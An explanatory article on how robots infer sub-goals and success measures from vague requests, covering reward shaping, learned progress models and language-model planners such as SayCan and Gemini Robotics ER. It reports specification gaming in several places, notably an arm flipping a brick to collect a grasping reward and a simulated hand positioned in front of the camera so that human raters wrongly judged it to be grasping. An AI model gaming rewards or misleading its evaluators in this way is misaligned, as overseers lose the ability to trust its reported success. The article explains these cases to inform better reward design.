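# How robots infer sub-goals and learn to measure success from vague goals

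## What a vague goal leaves a robot to work out

In robotics, goal inference means turning a person's short request into something a robot can carry out and check. Requests like "set the table" or "find the hazardous barrel" are vague, or "underspecified" as papers often call them, because several outcomes fit the words but the person would accept only some of them. The robot has to fill in the steps the person left to common sense, and it has to work out how to tell whether the result is what the person wanted. For a long time, engineers supplied both by hand for each task. Since the 2010s, researchers have tried to get robots to infer them from recordings of people at work, from pictures of finished tasks, or with the help of large models trained on text and images.

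*BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), a public benchmark of 1,000 household activities for simulated robots, contains three versions of "clear the table after dinner", each with a different required end state. Lay annotators defined each activity in a formal language, listing the objects, where they start, and the conditions that must hold at the end. In *clearing_the_table_after_dinner-0*, two cups, four bowls and a bottle of ketchup stand on a table, and the task is complete once all seven are inside buckets. In *clearing_table_after_dinner-0*, the dinner is chicken and spinach on one plate. The food has to end up in a plastic container in the refrigerator, and the plate in the sink or next to it. In *clearing_table_after_supper-0*, meatballs go into containers in the refrigerator, and plates and forks go into the dishwasher.

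### What the request leaves open

The request names no object except the table, so the robot has to work out which things should go. In the bucket version the ketchup goes, but a vase of flowers presumably would not. Sometimes a robot cannot tell by looking. Kaelbling, LaGrassa and Lozano-Pérez (2021), in *Specifying and achieving goals in open uncertain robot-manipulation domains*, point out that people's goals generally describe states of the world, not of the robot, and that the robot may have to search or measure before it knows which object a goal refers to. Their robot's goal was to have a heavy oil bottle on a particular table. It picked up one bottle, felt that it was light, and fetched the other.

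The goal also leaves the end state open, since bucket, sink and dishwasher all fit the wording. Writing down the end state removes this ambiguity but introduces other oddities. The bucket version doesn't require the table to be empty, so a robot could put the full buckets on it and still meet the goal. The chicken version puts both foods in one container and both containers in the refrigerator, so one container goes in empty.

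All three definitions describe only the final state, so any order of steps that reaches it will do. Still, the containers have to come out of the cabinet before the meatballs can go into them, and the meatballs have to come off the plates before the plates go into the dishwasher. A condition that has to be met on the way to the final goal, such as the containers being out of the cabinet, is called a sub-goal.

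None of the definitions contains a condition about damage. A chipped bowl in a bucket counts as much as a whole one, and knocking over a chair on the way does not count against the robot. People leave out wishes such as avoiding damage because they take them for granted, and researchers have since designed experiments on how a robot might infer them.

A vague goal also leaves it unclear when to stop. In the supper version, the plates start out covered in crumbs, but the final conditions include nothing about crumbs or wiping the table. Some households would consider the job done once the last fork is in the dishwasher, while others would also expect the table to be wiped.

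### From the request to a policy

A robot acts through a policy, the rule or network that chooses its next action from what it observes. In many current systems the policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) describes a typical VLA, which takes in the instruction, colour images and the robot's joint angles, and outputs seven numbers. Six specify how the hand should move and turn, and one controls the gripper. A vision-language model (VLM) answers questions about pictures or video but does not produce movements. For example, someone could show it the dining table and ask whether any dishes remain. Much of the training data for VLAs consists of demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task or steering a robot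 through it.

An execution, which papers often call a "rollout", is one complete attempt by the robot. A success measure is any rule, written or learned, for judging whether the robot has achieved the goal in an execution or how much progress it has made. A success detector is a success measure that outputs only yes or no. A progress estimate scores progress, usually from 0 to 1. With four of the seven items in the buckets, the detector outputs no, and an estimate that simply counts items outputs 4/7, or about 0.57. In reinforcement learning, where a robot learns by trial and error, the success measure also supplies the reward, the number that training maximizes.

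### Why a reward at the end teaches slowly

The obvious reward for clearing a table is 1 if the table is clear at the end and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a sparse reward. It fits the goal but is hard to learn from. An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random, so it earns 0 again and again, even when the gripper nearly grasps the cup. When an attempt does succeed, the reward doesn't show which of the hundreds of movements were useful.

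In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated arm 7.5 seconds, or 150 control steps, to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. With a sparse reward, the arm learned to lift a brick and to stack one already in its gripper, but it never learned the whole task, because random movement almost never produces a grasp followed by a stack. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in a puzzle world, using small language models instead of robots. The models trained on groups of attempts, and whether they learned a rare correct action depended on the expected number of groups in which that action succeeded. About 35 such groups gave even odds of learning it. That number may not apply to robot arms, but the dependence on early lucky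 successes very likely does.

Sparse rewards work better for a policy that already succeeds now and then, which is why they have become more usable since VLAs arrived. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) started from VLAs that had learned from demonstrations and used only one yes-or-no outcome per execution, which it converted into separate weights for the individual steps. On three two-armed tasks with real robots, success rose from 36%, 44% and 12% to 92%, 88% and 38%, so the task with the weakest start also ended lowest. In *Where Success Breaks* (2026), however, training the VLA π0.5 in simulation with a yes-or-no reward did not converge reliably, since an execution that barely succeeded received the same reward as an efficient one. Training with a reward that took account of progress was faster and reached higher final performance.

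Engineers had long been adding such intermediate rewards by hand. Popov and colleagues paid their arm 0.125 for having its fingers around the first brick, 0.25 for having that brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for stacked bricks. Paying for the grasp and the stack alone got the arm to grasp, slowly. With the payment for reaching added, it grasped sooner and still went no further. The full task came within reach only with payments that rose smoothly as the fingers neared the first brick and as the lifted brick neared the second one. (There was another way out. When executions began at random points along an already successful attempt, the plain final reward was enough.)

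### A bonus that a robot can collect for ever

Intermediate rewards are easy to get wrong. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for clearing two cups from a table, and the designer adds 1 point each time it puts a cup into a bucket. The robot gets 12 points if it puts both cups in. But it could also put one cup in, take it out and put it in again indefinitely, getting 1 point each time and exceeding 12 on the thirteenth. Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a case from 1998. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm were training an agent to ride a bicycle, and rewarded it for driving towards the goal without penalising it for driving away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

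Klassen's slides present a 1999 paper in which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses are safe. Their answer is potential-based shaping. The designer assigns every state s of the world a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher the closer the state is to the goal. For a move from state s to the next state s′, the robot receives, on top of the original reward, the bonus

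F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 (usually just below 1) by which a reward loses value for every step of delay. Added up over an execution, with each bonus discounted for its delay, the bonuses come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential, remains. This holds if the last state has potential zero or is so far off that discounting makes its term negligible. The robot cannot change where it started, so the bonus shifts every policy's total by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

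In the loop with the cup, let Φ be 0 when the cup is on the table and 1 when it is in the bucket, and let γ be 0.9. The robot takes the cup out one step after putting it in, so the reward for taking it out counts only 0.9 times as much.

| Bonus rule | Cup goes in | Cup comes out | Value of one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each cup put in | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | +1 | −1, worth −0.9 | +0.1 |
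| Potential-based, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | +0.9 | −1, worth −0.9 | 0 |

The middle row matters because rewarding a robot for the plain increase in progress looks natural. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which introduces a learned reward for precise manipulation, proves that this rule changes the objective, and interprets the change as an incentive to reach a high-progress state quickly and stay there instead of finishing. Strictly, standing still earns no reward under the rule because progress doesn't change, and the robot gains reward instead by repeatedly losing progress and regaining it.

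The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* adds a converse: unless one assumes more about the problem, any other kind of added bonus may make a worse policy come out best. The scheme works well with sub-goals. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent had to collect numbered flags in a grid in the right order, and a potential that rose with each flag shortened learning considerably. But someone still has to supply Φ, and a good Φ is essentially a good estimate of progress. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) derives one from a VLM's choices between pairs of images. The guarantee also covers only the bonus. If the final reward is for the wrong thing, the policy that best achieves the wrong thing is still optimal after shaping.

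### The flipped brick and the hovering hand

While Popov and colleagues were designing their rewards, the arm found several ways to earn them without stacking anything. In one version it held on to the brick, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In another it flipped the brick over, which was easier than grasping it but still earned the grasping reward. The researchers had treated a height of 3 cm as the sign of a grasp, since only a brick in the gripper could be that high, but the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies that point as the bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down.

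Getting a high reward without achieving what the designer wanted is called reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues, who prefer the term specification gaming, had collected around 60 examples by 2020. In principle, a potential-based version of the grasping reward would have helped. Flipping would have brought no lasting gain, and stacking would have remained the best policy because the final reward for stacked bricks was sound.

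Final rewards are not always sound, though. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a designer who defines a stacked brick by the height of its bottom face must also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Even these conditions don't check whether the gripper has let go. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, include an open gripper in their example of a hand-written success condition for a bowl resting on a plate. They note that the effort of writing such conditions grows with every task a robot takes on. This is a large part of the case for reward models, which are learned models that grade many tasks from video and a description.

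A robot can learn its measure of success from people, though this does not remove the problem of a vague goal. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (June 2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the example of a robot cleaning a table, a task whose reward nobody knows how to write in terms of the robot's sensors. In their method, a person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward from these choices, giving a higher total to the clip the person is more likely to prefer. The robot's policy is trained on this reward, and the person compares new clips of its behavior. The method worked well on some tasks that are easier to judge than to describe. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an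 hour of a person's time. A hand-written reward took two hours to produce and gave a less elegant flip.

The same post describes a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It moved between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping, and the human evaluators approved. The error came from their judgments rather than from a faulty formula. They were watching a flat picture, in which a hand in front of a ball looks much like a hand around it, and the training favoured whatever they approved of. OpenAI drew thick white lines into the scene so that people could judge depth. This fixed the problem for this task, but it depended on somebody noticing the problem.

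### Which steps, and what counts as success

A vague goal thus requires the robot to infer two things. The first is the steps, such as taking containers out of the cabinet, putting the meatballs in them, and loading the plates into the dishwasher. The second is the conditions under which the person would call the table cleared. These problems can be separated in theory, and researchers often work on one while taking the other as given, but a mistake in either carries over into the other.

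Some progress estimates generate a list of the remaining actions, then score the robot against it. Liang and colleagues warn that a wrong list produces a smooth score for the wrong procedure. If the list for the supper table omits the leftovers, the estimate climbs steadily to 1 even though the robot is loading plates into the dishwasher with meatballs still on them.

A correct final check can also reward steps that reached the goal only by accident. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal and Norouzi, 2019) describes an agent in a maze that receives a command such as "Right, Up, Up, Right" and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Several routes reach the goal, but only one follows the command. An agent that learns one of the others scores perfectly in this maze but is likely to fail on the next command. Similarly, a table-clearing robot trained in a kitchen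 where the bucket always stands to the left of the table could learn to go left instead of looking for the bucket.

A faulty measure of success also distorts the robot's choice of steps. A success detector that checks only for a bare tabletop will accept the table whether the dishes are in the dishwasher or on the floor. A robot trained with this detector gets no extra reward for using the dishwasher, and if it is also rewarded for speed, it will learn to sweep the dishes onto the floor.

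## Finding the steps of a task in a few videos: the door-opening experiment

Opening a door takes at least two steps, putting a hand on the handle and swinging the door. A video of someone doing it doesn't mark where one step ends and the next begins. Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, had a computer find such steps in about a dozen phone videos and learn from the same videos how to score each step. They then used the scores as the reward for a real robot arm. To their knowledge, nobody had previously taught a robot a complex manipulation skill directly from unlabelled video of a person.

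### Cutting a video where the picture changes

The method uses Inception, a neural network already trained to sort photographs into categories. Its middle and upper layers produce about 1.45 million numbers, called features, for each video frame. Some features respond to edges, others to whole objects. Sermanet and colleagues left the network unchanged and looked only at how its features vary over time.

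Most features barely change from frame to frame while a hand rests on a door handle, but many change together once the door swings. The algorithm tries possible cuts and keeps those that make the features vary least within each segment, measured by their average standard deviation. It does this for each video separately, and a person has to choose the number of segments. Trying every combination of cuts soon becomes slow, so a quicker version cuts the video in two and then cuts each part again.

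The researchers compared the cuts with steps that people had marked. They measured overlap by dividing the time that a found step and a marked step share by the total time the two cover. With two segments, this overlap averaged 76% for door opening and 92% for pouring a drink, compared with 53% and 66% for random cuts. With three segments, it fell to 67% and 59%, compared with 55% and 53% for random cuts. So the method finds one big visual change well, but it is not much better than chance at finding a second one in the pouring videos. When it split those videos in two, the cut usually fell when the glass was about half full, which is more a visual change than a step in the task.

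### From segments to a reward

Next, the method looks for features that distinguish a step from the rest of the task. It pools the videos and gives every feature a rating for each step:

z = 5 |μ⁺ − μ⁻| − (σ⁺ + σ⁻).

Here μ⁺ is the feature's average during the step, μ⁻ is its average at all other times, and σ⁺ and σ⁻ are the corresponding standard deviations. A feature rates highly if its value during the step is steady and clearly different from its value at other times. A feature that responds to shadows moving across the door would rate poorly. The method keeps the 32 highest-rated features, and a new picture scores highly for a step if these features are close to their averages for that step.

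With so few videos, keeping more features can reduce accuracy. In a test on pouring, accuracy was good with 32 to 64 features but fell to zero with 8,192 or more. Yet a simple linear classifier that used all 1.45 million features did slightly better than the selection method. On new videos cut into two steps, the classifier's overlap with the human labels was 75% for the door and 69% for pouring, roughly double the overlap from random guessing.

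The last stage combines the step scores R₂, R₃ and so on into one reward:

R = 2R₂ + 4R₃ + 8R₄ + …

The reward omits the first step because it is just the starting position. Each weight is larger than all the earlier ones together, so at full score an open door is worth more than all the earlier steps combined. The arm collects this reward at every moment, unlike a potential-based bonus, which cancels out over an execution. If touching the handle were worth as much as opening the door, the arm could therefore keep holding the handle and never open the door.

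The reward depends only on the current picture, so a glass that is already full at the start of a video gets a high score even if no one pours. That is reasonable for someone who wants a full glass, but it means a high score does not show that the earlier steps took place.

### The arm at the door

The robot experiment used an arm with seven joints, a two-finger gripper and a camera above its shoulder. The researchers first guided the arm by hand to give it a rough starting movement. This demonstration was deliberately imperfect and opened the door only about 10% of the time. It recorded the arm's positions but no images. The reward, which measured the arm's success, came from 11 separate videos without arm positions, some of which showed other doors or a human hand.

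The robot then practised for 11 rounds of ten attempts each. After each round, the learning algorithm averaged the motor commands from the ten attempts, giving far more weight to those with a high reward, and the next round started from that average. The success rate reached 100%. The researchers also ran the same algorithm with a reward from a motion sensor on the door handle, which directly measured whether the door was opening. The robot learned about as fast with the video rewards as with the sensor, or faster, even when the videos showed only people or different doors.

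The experiment is good evidence that a measure learned from a few videos can replace a purpose-built sensor, at least for one arm at one door with a fixed camera. It is weaker evidence that finding the intermediate steps helped. The score for "hand on handle" was noisy in some test videos and wrong in one. The arm also started with a movement that sometimes opened the door, and a robot that already succeeds now and then can often learn from a reward for the final result alone. When a video is cut into two segments, the formula drops the first and rewards only the final step. Pouring would have been a more useful demonstration, since a sensor for it is hard to build, but the robot did not attempt it.

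### How to build a boat

Changes in the picture are only a rough guide to the steps of a task. In *Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions* (2023), Luo, Mao and colleagues instead divided demonstrations into steps by the purpose of each step. They ran most of their experiments in Crafting World, a grid world inspired by Minecraft. To craft a boat there, an agent needs a plank, which requires wood, which requires an axe.

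Each demonstration came with a short description, such as "mine-wood then craft-wood-plank". The program had no definitions of these terms and no labels showing which part of the demonstration each referred to. For each term, it had to learn a classifier, a network that estimates from the state of the world whether the sub-goal has been reached.

The program considers different ways of dividing a demonstration among the terms in its description. A division gets a high score if the actions in each part make sense for an efficient agent pursuing that sub-goal. Walking straight to a tree makes sense for getting wood but not for fetching a key on the other side of the map. The score is also higher if, at each boundary, the classifier for the finished sub-goal outputs yes and the classifier for the next one outputs no. The program finds the best division, adjusts the classifiers to raise its score,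 and repeats. It also learns to give the true description a higher score than false ones.

The program then works out which sub-goals might depend on which. It counts how often one came true before another in the demonstrations. For sub-goals o₁ and o₂, the dependency is

d(o₁, o₂) = (times o₂ came before o₁) / (times any sub-goal came before o₁).

The training descriptions covered the recipe for a boat only in parts, with "grab-axe then mine-wood", "mine-wood then craft-wood-plank" and "craft-wood-plank then craft-boat" as separate tasks. Given only the goal of crafting a boat, the planner first looks for a direct solution. If it finds none, it adds sub-goals that tended to come earlier, trying the most plausible lists first and slightly favouring short ones. This can produce the sequence axe, wood, plank, boat. The A* search algorithm then finds the individual moves.

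Luo and colleagues tested the agent on new goals in two ways. In the first test, it received step-by-step descriptions that combined familiar terms in new ways. It completed 97.8% of these tasks, compared with 99.6% for combinations it had trained on. The success rate of the best alternative, which learned a reward from the demonstrations, fell from 36.5% on familiar combinations to 1.8% on new ones. In Playroom, a two-dimensional room with continuous movement and obstacles, the agent completed 78.2% of tasks with new combinations, compared with 31.5% for the best alternative.

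The second test is closer to a vague request, because the agent received only the final goal. The eight goals included the boat. On those that took four or five sub-goals, the planner had to examine 4,311 possibilities to reach a 70% success rate, while a blind search needed 19,220. A planner given the sub-goals but not their dependencies did worse than a blind search, probably because it wasted time on lists of sub-goals that made no sense.

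These results depend on help that a robot in a kitchen would not have. The planner had an exact model of what every action would do, and the world had no randomness. Each task also came with 400 expert demonstrations, all with descriptions. The dependency counts can also make a habitual order look necessary. A bed in Crafting World requires wool and planks, which can be collected in either order, but every demonstration that collects wool first is counted as a case where planks might require wool.

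### Folding a T-shirt in stages

More recent work has again divided real robots' tasks into stages, usually with people naming the steps. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for folding T-shirts. Earlier models often labeled progress by elapsed time, so a frame halfway through a video counted as 0.5. But flattening a crumpled shirt can take a few seconds or a few minutes, so the same flat shirt could receive any value from 0.2 to 0.8.

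For SARM, annotators marked five steps in each video: grabbing the shirt, moving it to the centre of the table, flattening it, folding it, and putting it in the corner. On average, these took 5%, 5%, 25%, 55% and 10% of the time. Every step then received this average share of the total progress, no matter how long it took in a particular video. At a fraction τ of the way through step k, the label is

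y = (shares of all steps before k) + (share of step k) × τ.

A shirt that has just been flattened is therefore always at 0.35, and one halfway through folding is at 0.35 + 0.55/2 = 0.625. SARM consists of two networks. The first identifies the current step from about eight seconds of video, and the second estimates how much of that step is complete.

Chen and colleagues used these estimates to select what a robot should imitate from 200 hours of demonstrations. Moments when progress rose quickly got full weight, and moments when it fell got none. The resulting policy folded a flat shirt in 10 of 12 attempts and a crumpled one in 8 of 12. A policy that imitated everything equally folded the flat shirt once and the crumpled one never. When ReWiND, an earlier reward model that has no stages, was used instead, the policy succeeded 6 times with the flat shirt and 3 times with the crumpled one,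 so some of the gain, but not all of it, would have come from any sensible selection. Twelve attempts per condition is not many, though the differences are large.

The stages also helped SARM score failed attempts. In one, the robot nearly finished folding a shirt, crumpled it, and put it in the corner anyway. ReWiND gave this ending a high score, but SARM did not.

Such labels take work for every new task. *SARM2* (2026) reduces that work by sorting video segments into 22 classes based on basic actions that many tasks share. Another approach is to have a model list the steps.

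### Writing down what remains to be done

In *ProcVLM*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model that first writes out the remaining actions and then estimates progress. Suppose the instruction is "clean the table" and there are two tissues on the table. The steps are to grasp the left tissue, put it in the bin, grasp the right tissue, and put it in the bin. Once the first tissue is in the bin, the model should list the last two actions and estimate progress at around one half.

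The training data came from about 400,000 robot recordings, which larger models had divided into steps. Each step counts for a roughly equal share of the total progress, adjusted somewhat for its duration. Within a step, progress rises with how much the picture changes, so a robot that stands still makes almost none. Sermanet and colleagues had used visual change to find the steps, whereas here it measures progress through steps that a model has already named.

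To find out whether writing the steps down helps, Feng and colleagues removed parts of the method and tested how well each version distinguished successful real-robot executions from failed ones. Each version was given one successful demonstration per task. The numbers below are correlations between the model's judgments and the actual outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

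| Training on divided recordings | Writes the remaining steps | Gives only a score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| No | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Most of the benefit came from training on recordings divided into steps. Having the model write down the steps helped a little after that training but made performance worse without it, plausibly because the model's lists were poor.

Good lists are hard to produce automatically. Feng and colleagues had people check the divisions of 92,465 recordings, and only 49% were entirely correct. A recording failed if it had even one wrong description or one boundary more than a second off. In DROID, a large collection of real-robot recordings, only 33% passed, partly because many instructions were missing or vague. The researchers still used the wider collection for the first phase of training, followed by about 15,000 recordings selected by hand.

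Rewards from the finished model, ProcVLM, helped a real robot stack bowls. After 5,000 training steps, the robot scored 62.5% with ProcVLM's rewards and 37.5% with plain imitation. After 10,000 steps, the scores were 83.3% and 70.8%. Each score comes from 12 attempts, with half credit for a bowl that slipped out or landed next to its target.

### Steps that the camera misses

All these methods rely on the camera to show which step the robot has reached. In Sermanet and colleagues' pouring videos, the reward once stayed flat while the glass filled, probably because the liquid was nearly transparent. Tightening a screw may barely change the image, and a camera cannot show whether a bottle is heavy.

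Even a clear image can leave it uncertain how far a task has progressed. Suppose a robot has to open a door, walk through and close it behind itself. An image of a hand next to the handle of the closed door could come from the beginning or the end of the task. A model that assigns equal probability to progress of 0.1 and 0.9 may report the average, 0.5, which is wrong in either case. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, address this by giving their model a memory of earlier images. The model also keeps several possible values and reports the one closest to its previous estimate. On a parcel-handling task, it tracked progress more accurately than SARM.

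### Steps in a different order

The second shared assumption is that the steps come in a fixed order. Sermanet and colleagues assumed the same order in every video, and Chen and colleagues discarded demonstrations that did not contain the full sequence. This is sensible for folding a shirt, which has to be flat before anyone can fold it neatly, but less sensible for unloading a dish rack, where the number of dishes varied and passing a dish from one hand to the other was optional. SARM classified 30 of 36 robot executions of the dish task correctly, and ReWiND classified 28. On the shirts, SARM had classified 35 correctly and ReWiND 27, so most of SARM's advantage disappeared on the more variable task.

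Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, make the order explicit by having the user supply the list of steps. Their model picks out the first unfinished step and estimates its progress. If k of K steps are complete and the current one has progress p, the total is

P = (k + p) / K.

One of their tasks is assembling a model airplane in nine steps. With six steps complete and a screw halfway in, progress is 6.5/9, or 0.72. If the robot drops the screw, progress falls to 6/9, or 0.67, but the robot still gets credit for the wing it attached earlier.

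The same rule underrates a robot that works in a different order. Suppose the list for the table with two cups, four bowls and a bottle of ketchup is cups, bowls, ketchup. A robot that starts with the bowls and the ketchup has put away five of the seven items but should still score 0, because steps after the first unfinished one earn nothing. Its score then climbs to 1 as it puts away the two cups. The user can supply a different order, but has to know which one the robot will follow. Luo and colleagues' descriptions are more flexible because they allow "and" as well as "then", and other researchers write such constraints in formal logic.

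Some tasks also let the robot skip steps. In the parcel task, the robot moves a parcel to the centre, flips it so that the label faces up, pushes it away and returns to its starting position. It can skip the move if the parcel is already centred and the flip if the label already faces up, so there are four possible sequences. Wang and colleagues give the robot credit at the start for any step it can skip.

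### Why a wrong list still produces a smooth score

A list with a missing step, like the one that omitted the leftovers on the supper table, still gives a smooth score because the formula spreads the range from 0 to 1 over whatever steps are on the list. The formula doesn't measure whether completing those steps achieves the goal. For example, attaching a wing takes three steps: placing the wing, inserting the screw and tightening the screw. When the screw is inserted but loose, the full list gives a score of 2/3, but a list without the last step gives 1. The shorter list's score still falls correctly after some failures, such as the robot dropping the screw.

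Common tests of progress estimates can also miss this error. Cao and colleagues measured their model's accuracy against progress curves built from the same kind of step list, so a model that perfectly followed a faulty list would get a perfect result. One of Feng and colleagues' main measures is whether the score rises in the same order as the video frames. A score based on the shortened list would pass that test, as would a score that simply rose with time. The time-based score does badly on failed executions because it keeps rising after the robot has gone wrong, but the score based on the shortened list might pass even there, unless the failure is a loose screw.

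## Splitting a request into steps with a language model: from SayCan to Gemini Robotics ER 2

In most of the methods above, the steps came from recordings of the task or from a person who wrote them down. A language model can propose steps for a request that nobody has recorded, because its training text covers many everyday chores. But it may propose something the robot can't do. Asked for help with a spilled drink, a model might suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if there is none in the room and the robot couldn't use one.

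*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce SayCan, an early system that combined a language model with a robot's record of what it can do.

### Useful, and possible right now

SayCan ran on a wheeled robot with one arm in an office kitchen. The robot had a fixed list of short skills, each with a description such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the sponge". Google's language model PaLM only scored these descriptions, giving each a probability of being the next line of a plan for the request.

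A second model, called a value function, estimated how likely each skill was to succeed from the robot's current state. It was trained by reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, so without discounting, a skill's expected reward is its chance of success. The value function predicts before an attempt what a success detector determines afterward.

SayCan multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product:

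score = P(skill is the right next step, given the request) × P(skill succeeds, given the current situation).

If a skill that fails makes no progress, the product is proportional to the probability that the skill moves the task forward. That assumption is slightly optimistic, since a failure can set the task back, as when a failed grasp knocks the sponge off the counter.

Suppose someone tells the robot "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and no sponge is in view. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

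| Skill | Right next step | Succeeds now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Find a coke can | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Go to the trash can | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The language model alone would have chosen to pick up a sponge that isn't there. The product of the two scores is higher for finding one first, and the *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* project page shows a real case of this. SayCan then adds "find a sponge" to the text of the plan and scores every skill again. The robot is now in front of the sponge, so picking it up might score 0.70 × 0.85, or about 0.60, easily the highest. The full plan was to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the person, and stop.

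So the robot planned to hand over a sponge and leave the wiping to the person. When the researchers changed the request to "I spilled my coke, can you bring me a replacement", the robot planned to fetch a new can instead. The original request could mean either, and SayCan cannot find out which one the person wants, so it takes whatever the language model rates as most likely.

### Plans that stop too soon

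Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, counting a plan or execution as successful if at least two of three judges approved it. In a mock kitchen where the robot had practised, 84% of the plans were right and the robot carried out 74% of the instructions. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%, so execution success fell more than planning success.

Removing the value function lowered the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen to 67%. The gap was widest on 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the kitchen, where the full system planned 64% correctly and the language model alone 18%. Removing the language model had an even larger effect. A policy that received each request directly, without a language model to split it into steps, completed none of the 101 requests.

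SayCan did worst on requests for an unspecified item, such as "bring me a fruit", and on requests that took many steps. It planned 73% of the long requests correctly and executed 47%. Most failures on these long requests came from stopping early, for example after bringing one object when the person had asked for two. SayCan can stop too soon because "done" is one of the options the language model chooses from, and the system doesn't separately check the kitchen against the request before the robot stops.

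SayCan also does not check whether a skill worked. After the robot tries to pick up the sponge, the plan lists that step as done, whether or not it succeeded. The value function may partly make up for this by giving "bring it to you" a low score when the gripper is empty, but Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary feedback may be missing. They point to follow-up work by Huang and colleagues, who fed the output of success detectors back into the plan.

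### One model to plan, another to move

Google DeepMind built such a check into the basic design of its Gemini Robotics models. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a system in which a vision-language model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, acts as the orchestrator and a VLA produces the movements. ER stands for "embodied reasoning".

The team's example is the request "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London". With the user's permission, the orchestrator looks up the travel itinerary and a weather forecast to choose suitable clothes. It then sends the VLA one instruction at a time, such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA splits each instruction into actions that take a few seconds each, such as taking the jacket from the wardrobe. Meanwhile, the orchestrator checks the camera images to confirm that the step is complete before moving on to the next one.

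SayCan chooses from a fixed list of skills, while the orchestrator can phrase an instruction in any words. This lets it handle far more requests, but also lets it give instructions that the VLA cannot carry out. The weather forecast supplies a condition that the person left out (clothes for rain), using information from outside the room.

The team tested the system on eight long tasks, including sorting trash and putting blocks in a drawer in nine steps. They compared ER 1.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, as the orchestrator and grouped the failures by cause.

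| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as orchestrator | ER 1.5 as orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA did not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the gain came from better planning. With both models, the rarest error was misjudging when a step was over, but these errors fell more slowly than planning errors, so their share of all failures rose from 13% to 18%.

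### Checking a step while the robot moves

A success check during a task has to be fast as well as accurate. To measure this, the Gemini Robotics Team replayed recorded executions and queried ER 1.5 five times a second, with a simulated delay for each answer. The team assigned each video frame the most recent answer available at that moment. If a model takes two seconds to respond, its "not finished yet" may be out of date when it arrives, and the robot continues a step that it has already finished. The team found that many models were too slow, regardless of how good their answers were with unlimited time.

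The check also has to combine views from several cameras. In one of the team's test tasks, the robot had to take an orange pack of biscuits from a basket and put it on a shelf next to a blue bowl, and no single camera showed enough to tell whether it had succeeded. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, name combining camera streams to determine when a task is done, such as putting a blue pen in a black pen holder, as one of the main improvements in the April 2026 version. They say the check lets a robot choose between retrying a failed step and moving on.

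ER 1.6 can also read instruments such as pressure gauges and sight glasses. In one test, it read 86% correctly, or 93% when it could zoom in and run small calculations, compared with 23% for ER 1.5. Reading instruments helps a robot check conditions that its camera cannot see directly, such as the pressure inside a closed tank.

Both versions judged success largely from still images. ER 2, released on 30 July 2026, checks success using video. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) lists spills, slips and misalignments as failures the model can now catch as they happen. A still image of a coffee cup in its place would not show that some coffee had spilled on the way if the puddle was out of view.

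Hansen and Xu also tested ER 2 as an orchestrator with a real VLA, with a simulated one, and with a person steering the robot remotely. It did better than ER 1.6 in all three settings. The last setting is a good way to isolate the orchestrator, because a person can nearly always carry out a sensible instruction, so most of the remaining failures must come from the planning or the checking.

### How far along, in five bands

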